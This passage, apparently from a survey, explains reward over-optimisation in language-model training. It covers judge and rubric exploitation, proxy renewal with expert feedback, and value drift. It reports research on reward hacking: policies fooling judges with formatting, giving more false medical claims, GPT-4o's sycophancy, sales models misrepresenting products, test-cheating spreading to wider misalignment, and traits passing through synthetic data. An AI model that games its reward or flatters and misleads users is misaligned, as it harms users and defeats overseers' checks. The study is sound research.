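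Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, followed a different curve, d · (a − b · d). Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data with n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar gains, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

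The experiment measures departure from the gold model's labels. Any gap between raters' labels and what people would want after careful thought is additional, and Gao and colleagues name that gap as the main limitation of their work.

### What later work confirmed and changed

DPO also over-optimises, although it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' curve to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the target. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than the exact formula. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

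Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a ceiling on the gain:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of target rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the logarithm is 7.6, so raising K above 7.6 does not raise the ceiling but gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful limit on KL divergence only to 9.9, and the ceiling from 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations.

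The theorem assumes that target rewards are independent and normally distributed, and that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. It therefore doesn't cover active learning that uses earlier labels to choose the next pairs. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the highest gain grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

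They also repeated some of the tests with 33.6% of the labels randomly flipped. The best gain still depended on the amount of data in the same way, though the fit was slightly looser.

### How a weaker penalty magnifies errors

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact expression for the target reward lost by training on a proxy. The error ε is the proxy reward minus the target reward. The best policy under the proxy is the best policy under the target with each response's probability multiplied by e^(ε/τ), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Overrating a letter by 1 point therefore raises its odds against another letter as much as a real 1-point advantage would. At τ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 22,000, as in the earlier example.

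The weight that errors receive grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/τ. The researchers conclude that the loss does too, but the loss must level off if rewards are bounded. In the table above, the average target reward can never fall below −1, however weak the penalty.

They also proved a worst-case limit on the loss when rewards are bounded. The loss is at most the standard deviation of the target reward, times the typical size of the error on the starting model's responses, times a constant that can be as large as e^(2B/τ)/τ, where B is the largest reward in absolute value. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, that constant can reach 7.4 at τ = 1 and nearly 5 billion at τ = 0.1. With a constant of 5 billion, the limit guarantees nothing, because the loss can't exceed 2 when rewards lie in this range.

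Both results describe the policy that exactly maximises reward under the penalty. In the researchers' experiments, best-of-n came close to this optimum, but DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the harm more reliably than its size in a particular training run.

### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) showed that some reward errors are harmless and a few help. If the proxy misscores a response but the score is still below the policy's current average, training usually still makes the response less likely. Errors on responses the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

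The second claim is consistent with the rise in gushing letters from 1% to 58%, because the theorem covers a fixed length of training. The longer the training, the rarer the response must be at the start for the claim to hold. A rare overrated response is harmless only if training stops before it becomes common.

An error in the proxy can help training when a mediocre response is much more common than the best one. Suppose the best letter has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, a mediocre letter has a probability of 30% and a reward of 0.8, and all other letters have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. In the simplest version of the model, the push towards a response is its probability times its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average. This is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best letter and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore comes to produce mostly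 the mediocre letter, and can stay that way for a very long time. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre letter −1, only the best letter has a positive advantage, so training moves directly towards it.

These proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy that computes probabilities from fixed features of each response. Experiments with language models gave the results some support. When a prompt contained two requirements and one was much easier for the policy, giving half credit for each sometimes taught it only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach both. Rubrics that award partial credit could likewise teach a policy only the easier requirements.

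Shang and colleagues also adjusted the usual accuracy test for reward models so that it ignores errors likely to be harmless. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked how well the accuracy scores predicted the improvement in target reward. The adjusted scores usually predicted it better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Testing a reward model on fixed pairs before training is therefore a weak guide to how well the trained policy will perform.

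### Exploiting a judge and exploiting a rubric

A policy trained on a rubric can gain undeserved credit because the judge misapplies the rubric or the rubric omits something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and compared the judges used in training with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in training. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in some runs, disagreed with the panel on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge in others, disagreed on 8%.

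To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers took the criteria that the judge marked as newly satisfied by the policy in the last 25 training steps. They calculated the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

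With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. More capable policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in undeserved credit.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, counted claims that the response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. For example, if a criterion required recommending a blood test and explaining why, a judge might give full credit to a response that only recommended the test.

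The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the judge's scores kept rising almost to the end of training. The method shows whether the policy is still learning the rubric's criteria, so it would not reveal a fault in the rubric.

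Training the medical policy with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not prevent its answers from improving under the rubric while being judged worse overall. When a panel of models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

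About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including a fact, a disclaimer or some formatting, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a medical answer should mention, but they struggle to list every way it could mislead. The trained policy wrote answers almost three times as long, with more claims overall and more false claims.

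This evidence has some weaknesses. For judging without a rubric, the researchers instructed the panel to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which may have helped the original model. No people compared the answers, and the researchers ran each configuration once and did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric to confirm the cause. Even so, the loss of factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

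HealthBench scores kept improving under the stronger judge, but that benchmark also gives about three quarters of its weight to things an answer should contain. A developer who relied on it would have missed much of the decline.

### What the remedies can repair

A KL penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably, but it restrains good changes along with bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping because the target score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

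The penalty gives little protection when the starting model already makes the overrated error fairly often, as with the flattering falsehood described earlier. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes an example where the proxy's largest error is on a common output. Even a method that could change the probabilities only within fixed limits reduced the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.04, while the proxy reward reached 0.87.

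Ensembles remove errors that differ between reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, as developers average a larger number of independently trained models with bounded rewards, the resulting policy approaches the one that the models' average error would produce. Errors that all the models share remain, as they do with repeated judging. These include any biases the models learned from the same judge's labels.

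Gradient regularisation is meant to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate without tying it to the starting model. It is based on the idea that a sharp peak in the proxy, where a tiny change in the response greatly changes the score, is more likely to be an error than a real difference in quality. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore penalise the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the policy towards flatter regions. They estimate the effect of this penalty by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it and computing it again.

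The table compares results for Qwen 2.5 models. The first column gives win rates against reference answers to general instructions, and the other two give accuracy on school mathematics.

| Restraint | Instructions, reward model (3B) | Mathematics, model judge (1.5B) | Mathematics, rule-based checker (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 44.2% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
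| KL penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Training against the model judge without a KL penalty almost destroyed the policy's accuracy, even though the judge was given the correct answers. In a similar run, a smaller policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty brought no benefit when training used a rule-based checker, which is much harder to exploit.

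The KL penalty also helped on general instructions, where the researchers stopped every run early. This suggests that a penalty can do more than early stopping, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found. In that test, however, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the win rates, so we can't tell from the results whether any method corrected GPT-4.1 Nano's biases.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that gradient regularisation could favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong. Their theory also assumes that responses vary continuously and that the true reward has no sudden jumps, and neither assumption fits text exactly. Fooling a judge with brackets probably depends on a sharp peak in the score, but a steady preference for comfort over candour probably doesn't, because small changes in a letter's wording would hardly affect the score. Gradient regularisation may therefore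 leave that preference in place, and so may a KL penalty or an ensemble. None of these methods can make up for a rubric that gives too little weight to truth, because they all rely on its scores. Correcting that error takes new judgements of the policy's answers, which developers can use to update the proxy during training.

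## Renewing the proxy with fresh expert feedback during training

To renew a proxy, developers pause training, ask an expert to judge the policy's current outputs, update the proxy with those judgements and resume. They repeat the cycle until the expert's ratings stop rising or the money for expert time runs out.

The judgements need to cover current outputs because training makes the proxy's mistakes more common. In the earlier example of a proxy that overrates gushing condolence letters, about 8 in 1,000 random pairs would contain one gushing letter and one thoughtful one before training, and about 190 would after training at τ = 0.5. An expert comparing the later letters would see the mistake about 25 times as often, without having to know what to look for.

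### Early versions of the loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play video games using raters' choices between two clips, each one or two seconds long. They normally collected these choices throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, using a simulated rater, an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the game's objective from the early clips.

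Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text and retrained the reward model 19 times as the policy improved. They compared this policy with one trained using 60,000 labels collected only on the starting model's outputs. Human raters preferred the summaries from the policy trained with fresh labels for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. These comparisons were noisy, since a policy trained with 60,000 fresh labels lost to one trained with 30,000 for 60% of Reddit posts. Fresh labels made no difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style.

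Collecting labels continuously was also hard to manage. By the time Ziegler and colleagues identified a careless rater, the reward model had already been trained on some of that rater's labels. They also failed to notice in time that raters were favouring summaries that copied whole sentences, probably because copied sentences are easy to check. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, which leaves time to check them before training.

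Anthropic collected human feedback for its early assistant in batches. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), it typically gave crowdworkers new models every week. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls this procedure "iterated online RLHF" and explains that Anthropic used it because the reward models were least reliable at high scores. They had learned from few responses that good, but a trained policy produces many.

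More labels would improve a reward model even if they were not fresh, so the researchers compared two policies trained on the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. The first policy's data compared only responses from early models. The second's was divided equally between early models, models whose best responses a reward model had picked out, and policies from later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

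However, later rounds are harder to judge. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for responses from the early models and 67% for those from the later policies. Training also makes a policy's responses more alike, so the researchers collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

### What renewal can't repair

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured over-optimisation across four rounds of RLHF. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to simulate the human raters and trained a much smaller policy. In the first round, policies that moved far from the starting model received negative scores from the simulated rater. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the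 fourth with every method they tried.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the same initial model each round also worked best. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model, because its responses had become too uniform for further training to find good alternatives. A developer who stops too late may therefore have to discard the policy's training as well as update the proxy.

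### Two tasks and a simulated expert

Ye and Benton studied how to run this loop with as few expert judgements as possible. In their first task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on given topics. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment in enough detail for someone to carry it out. The proposals, about 360 of them, came from two training programmes for alignment researchers.

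A stronger model stood in for the human expert: Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. The stronger model wrote a detailed critique of each output, then scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy was the policy's own model, instructed to grade in the same way. This arrangement, called sandwiching, lets researchers check a weak grader against a stronger one without hiring anyone.

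To measure success, they first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised the average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The performance gap recovered is the share of that gain that a cheaper method achieves:

gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (score after training on the expert − starting score)

A method that raises the average story score by 14 points recovers 36% of the gap. The size of that gap depends partly on the researchers' judgement, because direct training eventually made the outputs repetitive and they decided by hand where to cut it off.

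The table gives the share of the gap each method recovered and, in brackets, how many times fewer expert judgements it needed than direct training.

| Method | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with updated grading instructions | up to 35% (50) | up to 35% (30) |
| Proxy fine-tuned on small batches of written feedback | about 80% (up to 20) | 100% (10) |
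| Proxy fine-tuned on large batches | 100% (3) | 100% |

Even for the proxy in the first row, the researchers used the expert's scores to find when training started to do harm, and reported the last result before that point. A developer without an expert would not know when to stop and could do worse.

### Updating the grading instructions

Rewriting the proxy's instructions is the less resource-intensive way to update it. A strong model read ten outputs, each with a critique from the expert and one from the proxy, and wrote a rubric meant to bring the proxy's grades closer to the expert's. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics and measured how well the grades from each correlated with the expert's on 800 other stories. They trained the policy on the average of the grades from the best three. Every 50 steps, the expert scored another 100 stories. If the expert's average score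 had fallen significantly, the researchers wrote new rubrics.

Renewing the proxy recovered up to 35% of the gap for stories, using about 3,000 expert judgements. At ten minutes each, these would take a human expert about three months of full-time work, instead of more than eight years. But almost all the gain came in the first round. In later rounds, the policy's stories already scored close to the maximum under the new rubrics, so the proxy's scores could do little to distinguish good stories from bad ones.

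For experiment plans, the rubrics did no better than the proxy's original instructions. Haiku 4.5 already graded plans fairly well, and Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit guidance.

They also tried giving the proxy complete examples of the expert's grading. With a single set of examples, the proxy's scores could correlate highly with the expert's at the start, but the policy over-optimised against this proxy sooner than against one given a rubric. Choosing two examples for each story topic worked about as well as using rubrics but required about 5,000 expert judgements. The same approach did not help with the plans.

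### The cost of knowing when to stop

Most of the expert's effort went into choosing between proxies and checking for over-optimisation, and very little went into teaching the proxy. Each rubric drew on only ten critiques, while choosing among the rubrics took 800 scored stories and each check took 100 more. The researchers did reuse the scores from these checks in later updates.

Small declines are expensive to detect. Suppose the expert's scores for different stories have a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between the averages of two separate samples of 100 stories then has a standard error of

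√(10²/100 + 10²/100) ≈ 1.4 points

so a fall has to reach nearly 3 points before it clearly stands out from chance. Detecting a 1-point fall equally well would take 800 stories per check, or more than 130 hours of a human expert's time at ten minutes a story. Comparing stories on the same topics would reduce this number, but the expert would still have to read a great deal that teaches the proxy nothing new.

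Checking less often saves money but risks letting the policy deteriorate too far to recover. The researchers could not replace the checks with a forecast, because their first-order estimates often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling. They suspect that the estimates miss sudden failures, such as stories that become incoherent or far too long.

### Learning from critiques and learning from scores

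Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's critiques made it robust enough for Ye and Benton to update it on a fixed schedule. In the version for stories that used the least expert grading, the proxy first learned from 3,000 graded outputs of the starting model. After every 500 training steps, the expert graded 1,500 new stories and the proxy learned from those too. The version that used the most expert grading began with 20,000 outputs and added 10,000 every 800 steps.

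The large first batch was necessary because fine-tuning on only a few critiques made the story proxy agree with the expert less than before. The cheaper versions also became unstable in later rounds, though the researchers thought different training settings might have prevented this.

Critiques worked much better than scores alone. The researchers trained another proxy to predict the expert's score directly, using as many graded stories as the version that used the most. Each update brought this proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time.

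A critique shows whether a story lost marks for its clichés, its plot or its ending, which a score of 55 does not. A proxy trained on critiques can use that reason to grade a story that fails in the same way but otherwise looks quite different. However, this proxy also wrote out an assessment before giving a score, while the other gave a score immediately, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra reasoning. The experiments did not include a proxy that reasons in words but learns only from scores, which would separate the two explanations.

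The proxy could also learn from critiques without scores. In another version, the researchers showed the proxy only the expert's critique and asked it to grade the story. They discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to write the remaining ones without seeing the critique. This closed about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the same number of critiques with scores. This method would suit human experts, who often find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to choose between scores of 62 and 65.

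The fine-tuning experiments also gave evidence that feedback on current outputs matters. Ye and Benton used proxies from successive rounds to train separate new policies from the beginning. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from feedback on the starting model's stories, did not. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on early outputs, but the later ones agreed better after several hundred steps. The later proxies had also learned from more critiques, so fresher feedback may not explain the whole difference.

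Critiques can go out of date too. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) trained models to shop online, do simulated household chores, run simulated science experiments and search for answers, while a second model, the critic, criticised each attempt. The typical mistakes of the model being trained, the policy, changed as it improved. When the researchers stopped updating the critic, success across the four tasks fell by an average of 8 points for one policy and 6 for another. On the science and household tasks, the smaller policy did worse with an outdated critic than with no critic. The tasks supplied the rewards, so this experiment needed no expert.

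### Choosing which outputs the expert sees

Ye and Benton tested whether the few critiques in each rubric are better chosen at random or by an acquisition function, which is meant to pick informative ones. They tried two acquisition functions. One picked the outputs whose grades varied most when the proxy graded each output ten times. The other picked the outputs on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither made the updated proxy agree better with the expert than random choice did, either at the start or after the policy had changed. Two prompts written from the same examples differed more than the selection methods' averages did.

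This result covers only choosing a few prompt examples from a pool of about 100. The researchers did not test selection for fine-tuning, where the proxy learns from thousands of critiques. Choosing by disagreement would save the expert little work anyway, since the expert has to score every candidate first. Christiano and colleagues earlier found that choosing clips on which an ensemble disagreed made some tasks harder to learn.

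Selection looks more promising in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, where Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. They used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the Gemma model did as well as one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. They project that a million comparisons would match a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

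Selection accounts for only part of this saving. Frequent updates also contributed, as did a small constant added to the training signal, which stopped the policy from collapsing partway through. The rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which chose at random with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives. The same model measured the final win rates. Human raters make systematic mistakes that the formula doesn't describe, so the saving with people would probably be smaller.

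### From a simulated expert to people

The same limitation applies to the results on stories and plans. Claude Opus both supplied the feedback and measured the outcome, so recovering 100% of the gap means that the outputs score as highly with Opus as those of a model trained directly on its scores. Human readers might not agree that the stories had improved.

Opus was also a fairly consistent judge, and its repeated scores for a story typically varied by 4 or 5 points. Baig and colleagues found that alignment researchers are much less consistent, so a proxy trained on their ratings would need more ratings, or the researchers would need time to discuss their disagreements. The expert was also much more capable than the policy, so the results don't show what happens when a model's plans are too sophisticated for the expert to judge.

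Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. They considered the differences between methods large compared with the variation between runs, but runs with identical data still differed noticeably. Their two tasks are also too few to show which kinds of work suit the method.

Some later work does use criticism from people. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) inferred rubrics from reviewers' margin comments on research proposals and essays. A model used each rubric to predict the comment on a marked passage, compared its prediction with the real comment and revised the criterion responsible for any mismatch. A model judge then scored predictions for new documents from 0 to 10. The rubrics raised the average score from 3.0 to 3.4 for research proposals and from 8.0 to 8.7 for essays. The gain for proposals was smaller than the variation between some sets of runs,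 which suggests that research taste is hard to extract from comments. Yoshida and colleagues also used the rubrics to revise drafts, but did not train a policy on them.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta ran the full loop with human raters on a large scale, over 15 generations of a model that plays characters in conversations on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each generation, trained annotators compared responses from recent conversations, and Meta updated the reward models and trained the next version. Meta discarded pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward models would not learn to favour those features. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased users' engagement in week-long trials, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. Over the project, the share of responses that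 broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

This shows that a company can keep renewing a proxy with human ratings for well over a year. But the annotators ranked responses by how engaging they were, and the trials measured how much people used the product. Somebody might keep talking to a character late into the night and regret it the next morning. Fresh engagement ratings would make the proxy better at predicting that they keep talking, but the ratings contain no information about whether they regret it.

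## Value drift in situations the proxy never covered

A policy trained to write condolence letters has over-optimised if its letters become gushing. Its values have drifted only if the change also appears outside its training tasks, for example if it starts assuring users that a failing business is sound.

Drift has at least four possible causes. The proxy may leave out part of the target. The model may learn a broad disposition from a narrow reward. Synthetic data may carry over traits of the model that produced it. Or people's values may change while the proxy stays the same.

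A model can also misbehave in an unfamiliar situation because its training never covered anything similar. This looks the same as value drift from the outside, and developers can tell the two apart only by comparing the model with earlier versions.

### Rewards that leave something out

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

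OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training changed for the update. OpenAI combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

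Two changes to how training signals are weighted can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.2 and 0.9. The flattering answer earns the higher total once the user ratings carry more than 36% of the weight. If they start with no weight, one change that shifts 20% of the weight to them leaves the frank answer ahead, but a second change of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead.

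A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer when they read it, but not whether acting on it did them any good. It is uncertain how much this feedback contributed to the problem, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without it. OpenAI also does not say whether the training prompts included conversations about anger or impulsive plans, so part of the problem may have been ordinary over-optimisation.

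*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied a similar omission. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Training used 1,024 items of each kind. For each item, the model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people, who each chose a version and gave reasons. Fine-tuning then trained the model to write the more popular version and to predict the audience's reasons. The instructions told the models to stay truthful, but the reward did not depend on whether they did.

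On new items, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of the simulated votes against the originals. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind, before and after training.

| Misbehaviour | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
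| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in posts about news | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Most of the increases are small. With 1,024 test items per task, Llama's misrepresentations rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to explain by chance. Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57, and El and Zou have no clear explanation for the difference.

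These messages all come from the tasks the models trained on. El and Zou did not test whether a model trained on sales pitches became less honest about anything else, so the experiment shows over-optimisation but not whether drift occurred.

### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Policies that learn to exploit a faulty checker sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Anthropic researchers reported this in November 2025, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication in a simple open-source training environment. Across four or five training runs in each setting, policies that learned to cheat for reward also did worse on separate tests of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend.

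A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose the log-odds of a model cheating on a programming test are the sum of two adjustable numbers. The first affects only programming tests, and the second affects every situation where the model could break a rule. At first, the model has a 1% chance of misbehaving in each situation. Rewarding successful cheating pushes both numbers up equally, because raising either one makes cheating more likely. By the time the model cheats on 99% of the tests, the log-odds have risen by 9.2, half of it from the second number. That half raises the chance of misbehaving elsewhere from 1% to 50%.

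The result depends heavily on how much the situations share. If the shared number influenced behaviour a third as much, it would account for only a tenth of the rise, and the chance of misbehaving elsewhere would reach 2.5%.

In the replication, misbehavior spread less when the researchers made the training environment harder to cheat in, or when they used inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating on the tests is acceptable. In the toy model, if this instruction raises the rate of cheating to 50% before training begins, training has to change the model only half as much, and the chance of misbehaving elsewhere rises to 9% instead of 50%.

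The researchers also fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents meant to break the association between cheating and other misbehaviour. Behavioural tests suggested that the training had instilled the new belief, but learning to cheat still made the model misbehave in other situations. Similar documents did influence later training when they taught the model a new association, so the difficulty seems to be in overriding an old one.

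### Traits that pass through synthetic data

A model that writes training data can pass on traits that no reader would find in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment to find out when the effect occurs. They told a "teacher" model to love wolves, for example, and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the wolf instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. They then asked the student questions such as which animal it liked best.

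The students often picked up the teacher's preference, but only under narrow conditions. The researchers used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping a model's weights fixed and training a small add-on to them. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned wolves with an add-on of one size. Before fine-tuning, it mentioned them in 8.9% of answers.

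| System prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested as ChatGPT | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. They could not explain the results Cloud and colleagues got with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

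Judges can pass on traits too, without writing anything the student reads. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), biased judges transmitted traits to a neutral student through preference labels, which carry one bit each. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student wrote all the responses and received only a judge's scores, but it acquired the judge's trait.

The explanation resembles Ye and Benton's condition for when training on a proxy improves the target. For a small training step,

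change in the trait ≈ η · covariance of (judge's score, sensitivity of the response to the trait)

where η is the size of the step. The sensitivity is how much likelier the student would become to write that response if its own trait were slightly stronger. Suppose a judge that loves owls scores four answers about tax, and the standardised scores are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Making the student slightly fonder of owls would change the log-probabilities of those answers by 0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02, through some accident of how the network stores what it knows. The average product is 0.01, so training makes the student fonder of owls even though none of the answers mentions them.

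We would have no reason to expect the same accident in a judge built on a different network. If that judge's scores were 1, −1, −1 and 1, the average product would be 0. This account fits the experiments, in which the researchers detected no transfer when a judge with the same preference came from another model or from other training data.

The hidden signal is also weak. Earlier work on preference labels first subtracted a neutral judge's verdicts to remove what the judges shared. In the design of *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, that shared part makes up 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect on the student.

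Developers often use a judge closely related to the policy, as Ye and Benton did for short stories. This is convenient, but it is also the arrangement in which hidden transfer is most plausible. A judge from another model family should prevent hidden transfer, although the two families may still share more obvious biases, such as a preference for long answers.

### When people change and the proxy doesn't

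A reward model fitted to last year's ratings continues to score responses by last year's judgements. OpenAI gives a mild example in its account of the GPT-4o update. People had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus.

Suppose a proxy overrates agreeable answers by 1 point when people ask for personal advice and makes no other errors. If these requests grow from 2% to 20% of conversations, the proxy's average error grows from 0.02 to 0.2 points, although neither the proxy nor the policy has changed.

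In this example, people's use of the system changed, though their values may not have. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and that no single default could suit all their preferences. A change in who uses a system could therefore also change the preferences it should meet.

Values themselves change when the same people want a different answer to the same question. The model might cause this. Someone who talks to an agreeable assistant every day could come to expect agreement and give other responses lower ratings. New ratings would reflect this change, but training on them would reward a preference that earlier training had helped to create. Someone would then have to decide whether to train toward the old judgement or the new one, because more ratings could not settle the question.

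### Training that carried over to unlike situations

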